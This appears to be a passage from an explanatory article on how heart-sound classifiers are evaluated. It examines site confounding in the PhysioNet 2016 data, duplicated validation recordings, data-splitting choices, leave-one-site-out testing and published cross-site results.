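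A high AUC at site e wouldn't be reassuring either, because the change from laboratory to hospital, and from one sensor to another, is a much better cue there than the site letter. Humayun and colleagues' counts of the two groups cover 2,018 of the site's 2,141 public recordings. If the rest follow the same pattern, one can treat the hospital and the laboratory as separate sources and repeat the calculations:

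| What the rule knows | Accuracy | Best balanced score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "normal") | 79.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Site letter | 85.4% | 0.74 | 0.786 |
| Site letter, plus laboratory or hospital at site e | 91.1% | 0.88 | 0.957 |

The last rule uses no information about anyone's heart, and its AUC is higher than that of Khan and colleagues' network. A model therefore needs more than the site letter to reach a pooled AUC of 0.94, but the extra information could come entirely from the equipment.

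The same may be true of the competition's hidden test. If site e's hidden recordings divide in the same way, a rule that recognises its laboratory and flags everything else would score 0.89 on the clean hidden recordings, against the winner's 0.86 on the full set. The hidden recordings come from new subjects, but those made in site e's laboratory still carry its acoustic characteristics.

Whether a network uses such a cue depends partly on what other information is available. An experiment that Khan and colleagues designed for another purpose gives some evidence of how strong the cue must be. Their two-branch model normally relies on the waveform, and it had an AUC of 0.943 without any artificial cue. They planted a cue to the diagnosis in the spectrogram, where the waveform branch couldn't detect it, and retrained the model on the same recordings. When the cue alone had an AUC of 0.825,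 the model still relied mainly on the waveform. When the cue's AUC was 0.966 or 0.995, the model switched to relying mainly on the spectrogram.

On this evidence, a cue that scores 0.79 probably wouldn't displace a better one, but a cue that scores 0.957 might. The experiment has obvious limits.

Khan and colleagues made only three training runs for each clue. They measured which branch the model mainly relied on, so it may have used the weaker clue as well. The waveform's own score of 0.943 may also be partly due to the site.

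### Comparing patients only with their own controls

Statisticians know this problem from ordinary medical tests, whose results can vary with a patient's age or with the laboratory that analysed the sample. The biostatisticians Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe developed a remedy called the covariate-adjusted ROC curve. A covariate is any such outside factor, and here it is the site. The method compares each abnormal recording only with normal recordings from the same site and notes what share of them it outscores. The average of these shares over all abnormal recordings is the adjusted AUC:

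adjusted AUC = sum over sites of (site's share of abnormal recordings × AUC at that site)

The adjusted AUC leaves out every between-site pair, as the within-site AUC does, but it weights the sites differently. The within-site AUC weights each site by its number of pairs, so site e gets 82 per cent of the weight and site a gets 8. The adjusted AUC weights each site by its number of patients' recordings, so site e gets 28 per cent and site a gets 44. The imaginary model that scores 0.71 at site e and is perfect elsewhere therefore has a within-site AUC of 0.76 and an adjusted AUC of 0.92, both from the same ranking. Anyone who reports a single figure of this kind should give the weights or, better, the AUC for each site.

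Site differences can also lower a pooled AUC. If every site had the same share of sick people, but one site's stethoscope raised all of the model's scores, healthy people from that site would outrank sick people from the others. The pooled AUC would then usually be lower than the adjusted one. Site differences inflate the pooled AUC only when sites with a larger share of sick people also tend to have higher scores, as can happen here.

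Adjustment also corrects only for the factors the analyst enters. Adjusting for the six site letters treats the two halves of site e as one, so its microphones could still raise the result. Adjusting for the sensor as well wouldn't help, because no sensor at that site recorded both groups.

### Does variety cancel the confound?

Some researchers think that mixing recordings from different sources is enough to prevent confounding. *Enhanced heart sound classification using Mel frequency cepstral coefficients* dismisses confounding on these grounds and concludes that its results are unbiased and generalisable. The idea behind this is reasonable, because if a study assigns many devices to its subjects at random, the differences between devices become noise and a model gains nothing by learning them.

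That argument depends on random assignment, however, which the PhysioNet collection lacks. Calculated from the collection's counts, the site-only AUC is 0.779 for sites a and e alone, which cover two countries. Adding the other four sites brings in four more countries and several more devices, and the AUC rises slightly, to 0.786. It would be 0.5 if all six sites had the same share of abnormal recordings, regardless of how many different stethoscopes they used.

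The paper's team used site a only to train the program that finds the heart sounds, and tested its classifiers on sites b to f. Dropping site a, which has an unusually high share of patients, lowers the site-only AUC on the hand-checked labels from 0.80 to 0.67. This is a real improvement, and it came from having sites that vary less in their share of patients.

The two halves of site e remained. A rule that passes site e's laboratory recordings and flags everything else would have a balanced score of about 0.91 on sites b to f, and the paper's best classifier scored 0.94. The comparison is approximate because the team kept only recordings with at least nine heartbeats, which may have changed the mix of sites. Still, the small gap between the scores casts serious doubt on the claim that confounding is "not a concern".

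The team also balanced its data by combining all 218 remaining abnormal recordings with 218 normal ones drawn at random, and repeated the draw fifty times. This stops a classifier from scoring well by always answering "normal", but it doesn't remove the link between the site and whether a recording is abnormal. Most normal recordings come from site e, so most of the ones drawn do too. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't depend on the overall share of abnormal recordings, so the site-only scores stay the same on average. To break the link, the team would have had to balance normal and abnormal recordings within each site, and within each sensor at site e, which is impossible.

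Adding whole collections can make the confound worse. Li and colleagues merged the PhysioNet recordings with two other public sets, saying that this "helps to radically improve" performance. By their counts, one of the added sets has 200 normal recordings and 600 abnormal ones, almost the reverse of PhysioNet's proportions, so the collection a recording came from became a new clue to the diagnosis. They also trained their model to recognise a third category, noise. Their tables list only 40 recordings as artifacts, all from one part of one of the added sets, so a model could learn to identify noise partly by recognising their source.

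## How do per-site breakdowns and leave-one-site-out tests work?

A per-site breakdown shows how well a model does at each of its training sites. Leave-one-site-out validation tests it on sites that supplied no training data. Either result can mislead if researchers split the data so that the training and test recordings share something else, such as patients.

### Four ways to split the data

| Split by | What stays together | What the score estimates | What training and test data still share |
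|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | One short clip | Performance on other moments of the same recordings | Recording, person and site |
| Recording | All clips from one recording | Performance on new recordings, often of the same people | Person and site |
| Patient | All recordings of one person | Performance on new patients at the same sites | Site |
| Site | Everything from one hospital or laboratory | Performance at a new site | Anything the sites have in common, such as a make of stethoscope |

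Splitting by segment leaks the most. *TriFusion-PCGNet* (Çakmak, Mirzaoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average PhysioNet recording lasts about 22 seconds, which is enough for four five-second segments. If a random split puts 80 per cent of all segments in the training set, a test segment from such a recording has a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three is in the training set. Those segments share the same heart, stethoscope and background noise, so a model can score almost perfectly by recognising recordings it was trained on, as Al Tawil and colleagues warn.

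Pala and Pala (2026) assigned whole recordings to the training or test set before cutting them into clips, so no recording has clips in both sets. *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* (2026), whose classifier reached 92.24 per cent accuracy, and *HSD-Net* (2026) did the same. One person's recordings can still end up in both sets, because all three papers split by recording.

Sometimes it is hard to tell which split a team used. Fakhry and Brery (2022), in *Comparison of window shapes and lengths in short-time feature extraction*, write that they trained on a random 70 per cent of "the extracted features", which could mean pieces of recordings rather than whole ones. But every sensitivity they report is a multiple of 1/28 and every specificity a multiple of 1/27, which suggests a test set of 55 whole recordings. That size is also puzzling, since 30 per cent of their 300 recordings would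 be 90.

A patient-level split is stricter. *Towards Automatic Heart Murmur Characterization from Multi-spot Phonocardiograms* (2026) describes five-fold cross-validation in which all of a patient's recordings go into the same fold. In some experiments, the team added extra clips from the rarer classes to the training data, but only from patients outside the test set, so that no patient was in both.

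### The copies in the validation folder

The duplicates in the PhysioNet download make up its entire "validation" folder, which looks like a ready-made test set. Khan and colleagues found all 301 of the folder's recordings in the training data. In a separate audit, Çakmak and colleagues matched every file by both name and SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents.

They also measured how much the copies help. Their network classified 99.33 per cent of the validation folder correctly, all but two recordings. In ten-fold cross-validation by recording, without that folder, its accuracy was 90.87 per cent. Comparing these accuracies understates the difference, because the network was worse at recognising abnormal recordings, which make up about half of the validation folder but only a fifth of the training recordings. Its balanced score in cross-validation, 0.857, is the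 fairer comparison.

Some 2026 papers still include the copies. *An Explainable Quality-Aware ECG–PCG Fusion for Cardiovascular Disease Detection* uses all six training folders plus the validation folder. In *DTF-STCANet*, Bilen, Çelik and colleagues (2026) count 3,541 recordings, which equals the 3,240 training recordings plus the 301 copies, and report 99.29 per cent accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. If the folds were random, about 540 of the recordings, or 15 per cent, had an identical copy in the training data when they were tested.

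The copies can't account for most of that accuracy, though. Even if the model got every duplicated recording right and made all its mistakes on the others, its accuracy on those others would still be 99.2 per cent. Bilen and colleagues report splitting by subject, which would have kept each copy with its original. It isn't clear how anyone could do this with the public files, which reliably identify subjects at only one site.

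Removing exact copies is easy. Khan and colleagues grouped files with identical contents before splitting the data, so both copies always ended up on the same side of the split. Hashing won't detect a trimmed or re-encoded copy, because changing a single byte produces a different hash.

### When the same person is on both sides

Khan and colleagues treat a recording-level split as the strictest one available for the PhysioNet collection because the release has no patient identifiers. Çakmak and colleagues found one exception. Site b has reliable identifiers for its 490 recordings, which come from 106 people. This let them run ten-fold cross-validation twice on the same recordings, first splitting by recording and then by person:

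| Result at site b | Split by recording | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.796 | 0.503 |
| Balanced score | 0.679 | 0.492 |
| Sensitivity | 0.596 | 0.173 |
| Specificity | 0.762 | 0.811 |

The network had apparently learned to recognise people, and with new people it did no better than chance. Recognising the site can't explain the difference, because all the recordings come from one hospital and one model of stethoscope. But the experiment is small, and site b's patients have coronary artery disease, which is hard to hear. A network trained on about 95 people may have had too little data to learn the disease's signs. Recognising people may matter less at sites where the disease causes a loud murmur.

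Two other teams describe patient-level splits of the PhysioNet data. Al Tawil and colleagues call their split "patient independent", but the check they describe is that no recording appears in more than one set. *AudioFuse* (2025) reports removing from its training data all recordings of patients who also appear in the official test split. Its model had an AUC of 0.861. Khan and colleagues rebuilt the model, tested it with a recording-level split and got an AUC of about 0.94. They attribute the difference to the split. Outsiders can't check either patient-level split because the other five sites have no public patient identifiers.

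Leaving out a whole site also leaves out its patients. If a model scores lower on a leave-one-site-out test than on a recording-level split, part of the drop may therefore come from testing on patients who weren't in the training data. Measuring that part requires a patient-level split.

### Leaving out one site at a time

The procedure below builds on the one in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024). That study used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, but the steps are the same for sound.

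1. Define the sites. Merge databases that come from the same place, and delete exact copies across the whole collection.
2. Leave out one site. Its recordings play no part in steps 3 to 5 until the final test.
3. Choose the preprocessing, features and model settings using the remaining sites only. Do this with a second leave-one-site-out loop inside the training data.
4. Choose the threshold from the predictions made in that inner loop, and fix it.
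5. Train a new model on all the remaining sites, and run it once on the site left out.
6. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and AUC for that site, each with a confidence interval.
7. Put the site back, leave out the next one, and start again with an untrained model.
8. Report the results for every site, then their plain mean, their spread and the worst site.

Step 1 requires some judgement about what counts as one site. Leinonen and colleagues combined three pairs of ECG databases because the members of each pair had a common origin. Otherwise, a model could have trained on one database and been tested on the other as if it came from a new source. In the PhysioNet collection, separating site e's laboratory from its hospital would leave only one diagnosis in each part, and an AUC can't be calculated without both.

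The inner loop in step 3 matters because tuning can favour shortcuts too. If a team compares settings on a random split of the five training sites, it may choose the settings that produce the model best at recognising those sites. Leaving out sites in the inner loop favours settings that work on new sites, but it takes more computing time. With six sites, each combination of settings needs 30 training runs, five for each site left out. Leinonen and colleagues recommend this nested design when a team has to choose a model and evaluate it on the same data.

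Preprocessing can leak information from the left-out site in less obvious ways. Many systems subtract a mean from each spectrogram and divide by a standard deviation. If the team calculates these two numbers from the whole collection, the training data reflect the left-out site's loudness and frequency response. The *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation* team avoided this by calculating them from 256 training clips and applying them unchanged to the test clips. Scaling each recording by its own peak is also safe, because it uses nothing from other recordings.

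The threshold needs particular care in this collection because leaving out a site changes the proportion of abnormal recordings in the training data. Leaving out site a, where most recordings are abnormal, lowers it to 13 per cent. Leaving out site e, where few are, raises it to 44 per cent. In both cases, the proportion moves further from that of the left-out site. A model trained without site e may therefore raise too many false alarms there, because abnormal recordings are much rarer at that site than in the training data. Choosing a new threshold with site e's own labels would hide this problem, but a new clinic has no such labels when it first installs the program.

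It's a mistake to pool the scores from all six rounds into one AUC. A score of 0.6 from the model trained without site a doesn't mean the same as a 0.6 from the one trained without site e, and pooling would also bring back the comparisons between sites that the test is meant to avoid. A plain mean of the six AUCs counts every site equally, which suits a question about performance at a new site. Weighting by the number of recordings would give site e two thirds of the total weight.

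"LOSO" can mean leave-one-site-out, but it often stands for leave-one-subject-out, in which each round leaves out one person. Leave-one-subject-out at site b would take 106 rounds, all testing a model on recordings from the same hospital and stethoscope it was trained on. If a paper doesn't define "LOSO", its results could be for new patients or for new hospitals. Leaving out a site is also called leave-source-out, leave-one-dataset-out or multiple-source cross-validation.

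### Familiar sites and unseen sites

A per-site breakdown needs no extra training. Researchers sort the model's test predictions by site and calculate the same measures for each. Recognising the site then no longer improves the model's score, except at site e, where it can still gain by distinguishing laboratory recordings from hospital ones. But every site also appears in the training data, so the model is tested on recordings from the same microphones and possibly the same people.

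Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of recordings. When Çakmak and colleagues grouped their results by length of recording, accuracy was 98 per cent for recordings of 10 to 30 seconds, 84 per cent for those under 10 seconds and 83 per cent for those of 30 to 60 seconds. The model may need a certain amount of sound, or recording length may vary by site and the differences in accuracy may be due to site. Breaking the results down by site as well as length would help to distinguish these explanations.

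A single test set is usually too small for a per-site breakdown. Pala and Pala tested on 486 recordings, 15 per cent of the collection. Site c has only 31 recordings, so the same share would be four or five, with only about one of them normal. Cross-validation is better because every recording is tested at some point, so the breakdown can use all 31.

The breakdown and the leave-one-site-out test are most useful together. The AUCs in this table are invented:

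| Model | Average AUC within familiar sites | Average AUC at unseen sites | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.86 | The model separates ill from healthy people, and this carries over to new sites |
| B | 0.88 | 0.58 | The model works only where it was trained |
| C | 0.54 | 0.53 | The model can barely separate ill from healthy people anywhere |
| D | 0.56 | 0.80 | Something is probably wrong with the comparison |

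A pooled score is most misleading for Model C. If the model ranks recordings by site first, its pooled AUC on the PhysioNet data would be about 0.80, even though it's nearly useless for diagnosis. Model B would look excellent in a per-site breakdown, and only the leave-one-site-out test would reveal its problem. Model B might depend on the equipment or on particular patients, but there are also more benign explanations.

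Model A's results are what a developer hopes for, but they don't rule out a shortcut that works at every site, like the chest tubes in the X-ray example. Model D's results are odd because training on a site should normally improve performance at that site. The most likely causes are small samples, different test recordings in the two columns, or a coding error such as reversed labels at one site.

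### Small sites and one very large one

Some PhysioNet sites are too small to give precise results. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a sensitivity p, measured on n abnormal recordings, is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Site c has 31 recordings, 24 of them abnormal. If a model flags 18 of the abnormal recordings, its sensitivity is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.92. Site d has 55 recordings, 28 of them abnormal. Flagging 21 of those gives the same sensitivity, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.91. Either result could come from a model that misses about two in five abnormal recordings or from one that misses fewer than one in ten.

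The next table does the same for each site, using the counts in *Integration of PCG spectrogram texture and deep features* and assuming that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75 at every site.

| Site | Abnormal recordings | Margin for sensitivity | Normal recordings | Margin for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 292 | ± 0.05 | 117 | ± 0.08 |
| b | 104 | ± 0.08 | 386 | ± 0.04 |
| c | 24 | ± 0.17 | 7 | ± 0.32 |
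| d | 28 | ± 0.16 | 27 | ± 0.16 |
| e | 183 | ± 0.06 | 1,958 | ± 0.02 |
| f | 34 | ± 0.15 | 80 | ± 0.09 |

Site c has only seven normal recordings, too few to estimate its specificity with useful precision. The formula fails with so small a sample because it gives an upper limit above 1 (0.75 + 0.32 = 1.07). The Wilson interval handles small samples better, but it still runs from 0.36 to 0.92 if the model correctly classifies five of the seven as normal. Each additional recording it gets right or wrong changes the specificity by 14 percentage points.

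Even these margins are too narrow, because they treat every recording as independent. Site b has an average of 4.6 recordings per person, and a model that misclassifies one of a person's recordings will often misclassify the others. If the correlation between a person's recordings were 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 3.6 × 0.5 = 2.8 times as large, and the margin for sensitivity would grow from 0.08 to about 0.14. The usual remedy is to resample whole patients instead of recordings when calculating the interval. Khan and colleagues do this for collections with patient identifiers, but it is impossible for most of the PhysioNet data.

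Treating clips from the same recording as independent observations makes confidence intervals too narrow. Pala and Pala's 486 test recordings yielded 1,984 clips, so an interval calculated that way would be about half as wide as it should be.

Small samples also distort the worst-site figure. If a model had a true sensitivity of 0.75 at all six sites, at least one site would still come out below 0.70 by chance nearly two times in three, usually site c, d or f. The worst site's result is still worth reporting with its confidence interval, because a failure at one hospital matters to that hospital's patients.

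Site e, by contrast, gives precise results, but leaving it out removes 66 per cent of the recordings. The model tested on site e has 1,099 training recordings, whereas the one tested on site c has 3,209. A poor result at site e could therefore partly reflect the smaller training set. One way to check is to train another model on 1,099 recordings drawn from all six sites and see how much worse its within-site results are.

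### How accurate are these estimates?

Leave-one-site-out validation is meant to predict how well a model will perform at a new hospital. Leinonen and colleagues tested whether it does, using 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained four kinds of classifier to recognise sixteen diagnoses and normal rhythm: two neural networks (a ResNet and a transformer), logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

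They first set one source aside to stand in for a new hospital. They used the other four to estimate performance in two ways: ordinary four-fold cross-validation, which mixes the sources and splits the data at random, and leave-source-out cross-validation, which uses each source as one fold. They then trained a final model on all four sources, tested it on the fifth, and subtracted its score from each estimate to get the estimate's error. A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. They repeated this with each source as the new hospital.

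The table gives the average error in AUC over the five repetitions, with its standard deviation in brackets. The AUC here is the mean over all diagnoses.

| Classifier | Four-fold cross-validation | Leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) |
| XGBoost | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

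Random splitting overestimated performance for all four classifiers, by 0.04 to 0.11. Leave-source-out estimates were close to correct on average, but individual estimates were often far off, and for three of the four classifiers they varied more than those from random splitting. When the team combined average error and variability into one measure, leave-source-out did better for every classifier. It also did better on a second version of the AUC, which pools the predictions for all diagnoses. Random splitting overestimated that version by 0.06 to 0.18.

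Cross-validation was no more reliable with a single source. The team trained models on one source at a time and compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation results from that source with results at the other four. The cross-validation estimates were too high on average in 19 of 20 combinations of source and classifier, by as much as 0.13.

Five repetitions are too few to show that leave-source-out has no bias. For the ResNet, the standard error of the average is about 0.06, so the true bias could be several hundredths in either direction. There is also reason to expect the estimates to be somewhat pessimistic, because each comes from a model trained on three sources, while the final model has four, and more variety usually helps. Leinonen and colleagues warn that this could matter a good deal with only two or three hospitals, but they still prefer a pessimistic estimate to an optimistic one.

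The sizes of these errors may not carry over to heart sounds. ECG machines use electrodes, so they differ from one another in other ways than stethoscopes do, and over 70 per cent of the ECGs came from China. But as with heart sounds, the recordings revealed their source, and the mix of diagnoses varied widely between sources. A network could identify an ECG's source 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for always naming the largest source.

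Leinonen and colleagues consider random splitting suitable when several hospitals develop a model together and will use it only in those same hospitals. New patients there resemble those in the training data, so a random split is a fair test as long as no patient is on both sides of it.

### The same idea in medical statistics

Medical statisticians call this design internal–external validation. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, for example by cross-validation. External validation tests a finished model on data from somewhere else. The combined method leaves out one hospital or study at a time, which gives a team several external tests without collecting new data. The team then trains its final model on data from all the hospitals, so the scores come from similar models that were each trained without one hospital, not from the final model.

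This tradition treats the variation between hospitals as a result in its own right. Suppose six sites give an average AUC of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.65 to 0.85. A prediction interval, which is the range for one further site, is much wider:

0.75 ± 2.57 × 0.10 × √(1 + 1/6) = 0.75 ± 0.28

The AUC at the next hospital could thus be anywhere from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 1.0, a perfect score. This range assumes that the six sites are a random sample of the places that might use the program and that their AUCs roughly follow a bell curve. The PhysioNet sites are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. More recordings from the same six sites would remove only the part of the spread that comes from small samples, and narrowing the rest would require more sites.

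## What happened when heart-sound models met new sites?

Most heart-sound models score much lower at sites that supplied none of their training data, although a few have held up fairly well. Newer models have replaced the ones tested before 2025, but those tests still give the most detail about individual sites.

### The organisers' own test (2016)

Clifford and colleagues, who organised the PhysioNet competition, ran a leave-one-site-out test on their sample program. Its balanced score fell from 0.71 in ordinary cross-validation to an average of 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Scores ranged from 0.47 at site b to 0.86 at site c. The other four sites must therefore have averaged about 0.55, only slightly better than guessing.

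Neither extreme is strong evidence about new sites. Site c has too few normal recordings for a precise score. At site b, Çakmak and colleagues' network did no better than chance on new people even when trained on recordings from the same hospital, so a low score there may not be due to unfamiliar equipment.

### Why the official ranking hid the problem

The sample program scored 0.71 again on the hidden test set, so its official result didn't reveal any problem at new sites. The make-up of the hidden set explains why. In this table, "clean" means the organisers didn't judge the recording too noisy.

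| Site | Hidden recordings | Share of hidden set | Clean abnormal | Clean normal | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 205 | 16% | 32 | 100 | Yes |
| c | 14 | 1% | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| d | 24 | 2% | 11 | 11 | Yes |
| e | 883 | 69% | 59 | 763 | Yes |
| g | 116 | 9% | 21 | 95 | No |
| i | 35 | 3% | 21 | 12 | No |

Familiar sites supplied 1,126 of the 1,277 hidden recordings, or 88 per cent, and site e alone supplied 69 per cent. The unseen sites count for more than the remaining 12 per cent suggests, because they have 42 of the 153 clean abnormal recordings. Even so, a program could fail completely there and still do very well. Suppose it classifies every clean recording from sites b to e correctly and calls everything from g and i normal:

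sensitivity = 111 / 153 = 0.73

specificity = 985 / 985 = 1.00

balanced score = (0.73 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.86

This equals the winning score. The winner can't have failed in this way, because its sensitivity was 0.94. But it could have made the opposite mistake and flagged nearly everyone at the new sites. That would have lowered its specificity by at most 0.11, which is consistent with its specificity of only 0.78.

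Sites g and i also supplied 79 of the 308 people in the hidden set, about a quarter. Counting each person once, instead of each recording, would have roughly doubled the new sites' weight.

### Two competition entries up close (2017)

Kay and Agarwal came third in the competition with a score of 0.852, using a neural network that worked from 675 measurements of each recording. They also trained a version without the data from site e, because the sensors there differed from those at the other sites. Clifford and colleagues report in their 2017 review of the competition that this version scored about 0.58 on the hidden recordings.

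The review reasonably concludes that the algorithm is sensitive to the type of recording and generalises poorly, but removing site e also removed about two thirds of the training recordings, and the team made other changes. The original entry combined several networks trained with different settings. The review lists 70 compressed features for the first version and 50 for the second, and it lists a correction for the imbalance between normal and abnormal recordings only for the second. The score of 0.58 covers all six hidden sites, not just site e, but site e has 77 per cent of the clean normal recordings, and specificity depends mostly on how a program handles those.

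The review also describes an entry by Plesinger and colleagues that combined hand-designed measurements with logical rules. It classified every recording from site c correctly, in both the training and the hidden data, and did extremely well at site e, but it called nearly every recording from sites g and i normal. It had an official sensitivity of 0.77, a specificity of 0.91 and a balanced score of 0.84, close to that of the hypothetical program above. At site i, 21 of the 33 clean recordings are abnormal, so a doctor relying on the system there would have missed nearly all of those cases.

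Competitors' results were generally worse at sites g and i than at the other sites, according to the review. The review suggests that programs may always need retraining for a particular setting or device. This would limit their use where they are needed most, since a clinic without specialists has nobody to label the new training recordings.

### A pretrained network, one site at a time (2021)

A more powerful network didn't solve the problem. In *Transferring cross-corpus knowledge*, Koike, Qian and colleagues (2021) started with CNN14, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds. They trained it further on the PhysioNet recordings, leaving out one site at a time, and averaged five runs for each site.

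They were responding to a large gap in sensitivity between two earlier experiments with VGG, a network designed for images. Its sensitivity was 93.7 per cent in the experiment that drew test recordings at random, and 33.3 per cent in the one that left out two whole sites. The training methods also differed, so the gap may not be due to new sites alone.

Koike and colleagues also trained a second version of CNN14 on artificially altered copies of the recordings, for example with some frequencies blanked out. The last two columns below are for that version:

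| Site left out | Balanced score, plain network | Balanced score, with altered copies | Abnormal recordings flagged | Normal recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | 0.54 | 26% | 17% |
| b | 0.59 | 0.62 | 68% | 43% |
| c | 0.65 | 0.67 | 74% | 40% |
| d | 0.58 | 0.56 | 41% | 28% |
| e | 0.49 | 0.60 | 84% | 63% |
| f | 0.51 | 0.55 | 18% | 7% |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.59 | | |

The plain network averaged 0.56, no better than the 0.59 of the organisers' sample program, which used only a few simple features. The two tests differ in some details, such as the treatment of noisy recordings, but this comparison shows no sign that five years of progress in audio networks had helped.

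The type of error also differed between sites. At site e, the network flagged most people, healthy or ill, while at site f it flagged almost nobody and missed 82 per cent of the abnormal recordings. A clinic couldn't tell in advance which problem it would have. Koike and colleagues gave the network equal numbers of normal and abnormal training examples every time, so the changing proportion of ill people in the training data doesn't explain the difference.

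The large number of false alarms at site e may also explain Kay and Agarwal's result. Training without that site leaves out the laboratory that supplied most of the healthy examples.

### Four collections (2024)

All of these tests stayed within the PhysioNet collection. In *Listening to the Heart* (2024), Han, Bondareva and colleagues tested a model across whole collections. They used a network that had come second in murmur detection at the 2022 PhysioNet competition and removed the parts that used patients' age, sex, height and weight because not every collection records them.

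Besides PhysioNet 2016 and CirCor, they used two collections that are new here. PASCAL has 832 short recordings, some from a phone app and some from a digital stethoscope in a Brazilian clinic. ZCHSound has recordings of 1,259 children, many with congenital heart defects. The team converted all four to 2,000 samples a second and reduced their labels to normal and abnormal. They then tested on each collection after four kinds of training:

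| Test collection | Training | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CirCor | Same collection | 0.695 | 0.580 | 0.64 | 11,529 |
| | One other collection, average of three | 0.795 | 0.290 | 0.54 | 14,788 |
| | Other three combined | 0.616 | 0.617 | 0.62 | 12,764 |
| | Vote of three separate models | 0.976 | 0.037 | 0.51 | 14,082 |
| PhysioNet 2016 | Same collection | 0.829 | 0.967 | 0.90 | 3,523 |
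| | One other collection, average of three | 0.641 | 0.307 | 0.47 | 7,014 |
| | Other three combined | 0.577 | 0.379 | 0.48 | 6,738 |
| | Vote of three separate models | 0.635 | 0.279 | 0.46 | 7,296 |
| PASCAL | Same collection | 0.574 | 0.783 | 0.68 | 16,076 |
| | One other collection, average of three | 0.667 | 0.286 | 0.48 | 15,961 |
| | Other three combined | 0.592 | 0.333 | 0.46 | 16,714 |
| | Vote of three separate models | 0.763 | 0.242 | 0.50 | 14,519 |
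| ZCHSound | Same collection | 0.862 | 0.841 | 0.85 | 7,384 |
| | One other collection, average of three | 0.505 | 0.720 | 0.61 | 13,641 |
| | Other three combined | 0.512 | 0.719 | 0.62 | 13,446 |
| | Vote of three separate models | 0.509 | 0.792 | 0.65 | 13,454 |

The balanced scores are calculated from the two columns before them. The cost measure comes from the 2022 competition and combines the expense of screening and treatment with that of missed diagnoses. It depends on the size of the test set, so it can only be compared within one collection.

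The largest drop was on PhysioNet 2016, from 0.90 to 0.48 with the other three collections combined. The model flagged 58 per cent of the abnormal recordings and 62 per cent of the normal ones, so its flags did not help identify abnormal recordings. Site e has about three quarters of the normal recordings, so the model must have flagged at least about half of site e's normal recordings to reach 62 per cent, even if it flagged every normal recording from the other five sites.

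The starting score of 0.90 is probably too high, because the team had to split the PhysioNet files by recording instead of by patient. The new datasets also differ from PhysioNet in their patients, not only their stethoscopes. CirCor and ZCHSound consist mostly of recordings from children, while many of the PhysioNet patients are adults with coronary disease.

The model's score on CirCor fell only from 0.64 to 0.62, but 0.64 was already poor. The CirCor label in this test is the cardiologist's overall judgement, which doesn't rest on sound alone, so any audio model may have little performance to lose.

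Han and colleagues conclude that models generalise better when trained on combined collections than on one. Balanced scores improved noticeably only on CirCor, from 0.54 to 0.62. They rose by less than 0.01 on PhysioNet 2016 and ZCHSound and fell slightly on PASCAL. Letting three separately trained models vote worked worst on CirCor, where it flagged 96 per cent of healthy people.

### A result that held up, mostly (2025)

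The best recent result on an unfamiliar collection comes from a network for detecting congenital heart disease. In *Congenital Heart Disease Classification Using Phonocardiograms*, Jabbar, Grooby and colleagues (2025) first trained the network to detect murmurs in CirCor, then trained it on 3,435 recordings of 751 people, nearly all children, from two hospitals in Bangladesh. On new patients from those hospitals, its sensitivity was 92.7 per cent and its specificity was 96.3 per cent. On PhysioNet 2016 recordings, which it had not trained on, its AUC was 0.893, its sensitivity was 55.5 per cent and its specificity was 98.6 per cent.

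The network's AUC of 0.893 is impressive given the change of country, stethoscope, age group and disease, but it missed nearly half of the abnormal recordings. One possible reason is that the threshold no longer suited the new recordings, even though the network still ranked them well. If so, a clinic with labelled recordings of its own could improve the results by choosing a new threshold.

It is unclear which recordings the team tested, however. Jabbar and colleagues describe a test on 300 recordings from the PhysioNet validation folder. (The copies in that folder do no harm here, because the network didn't train on the originals.) *Statistical feature embedding for heart sound classification* (2019) counts 150 normal and 151 abnormal recordings in the folder. With that mix, the reported sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 77 per cent:

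(0.555 × 151 + 0.986 × 150) / 301 = 0.77

Jabbar and colleagues report 89.7 per cent. That would fit a test set in which about 21 per cent of recordings are abnormal, almost exactly the proportion in the full public collection.

If they did use the full collection, the imaginary murmur detector from earlier, which misses every coronary patient, would have a sensitivity of about 57 per cent. That is close to the network's 55.5 per cent, so the network's threshold might be fine. But the detector's AUC would be only 0.784. To reach 0.893, the network would have to rank coronary patients above healthy people at least 75 per cent of the time, which is surprising for a network trained on children's murmurs and heart defects.

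Differences in equipment could have raised the AUC even without any training on PhysioNet data. If the network happens to give low scores to recordings from the sensors in site e's laboratory, it will rank most of the healthy people in the collection below the patients. Separate AUCs for each site would show how much of the 0.893 came from comparing people recorded at different sites.

### Spectrograms and waveforms on PASCAL (2025)

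*AudioFuse* compares how two kinds of input cope with a new collection. Its authors, Siddiqui and Saha, trained three models on PhysioNet 2016 and tested them on part of PASCAL:

| Model | AUC on PhysioNet 2016 | AUC on PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram only | 0.807 | 0.487 |
| Waveform only | 0.822 | 0.678 |
| Both | 0.861 | 0.718 |

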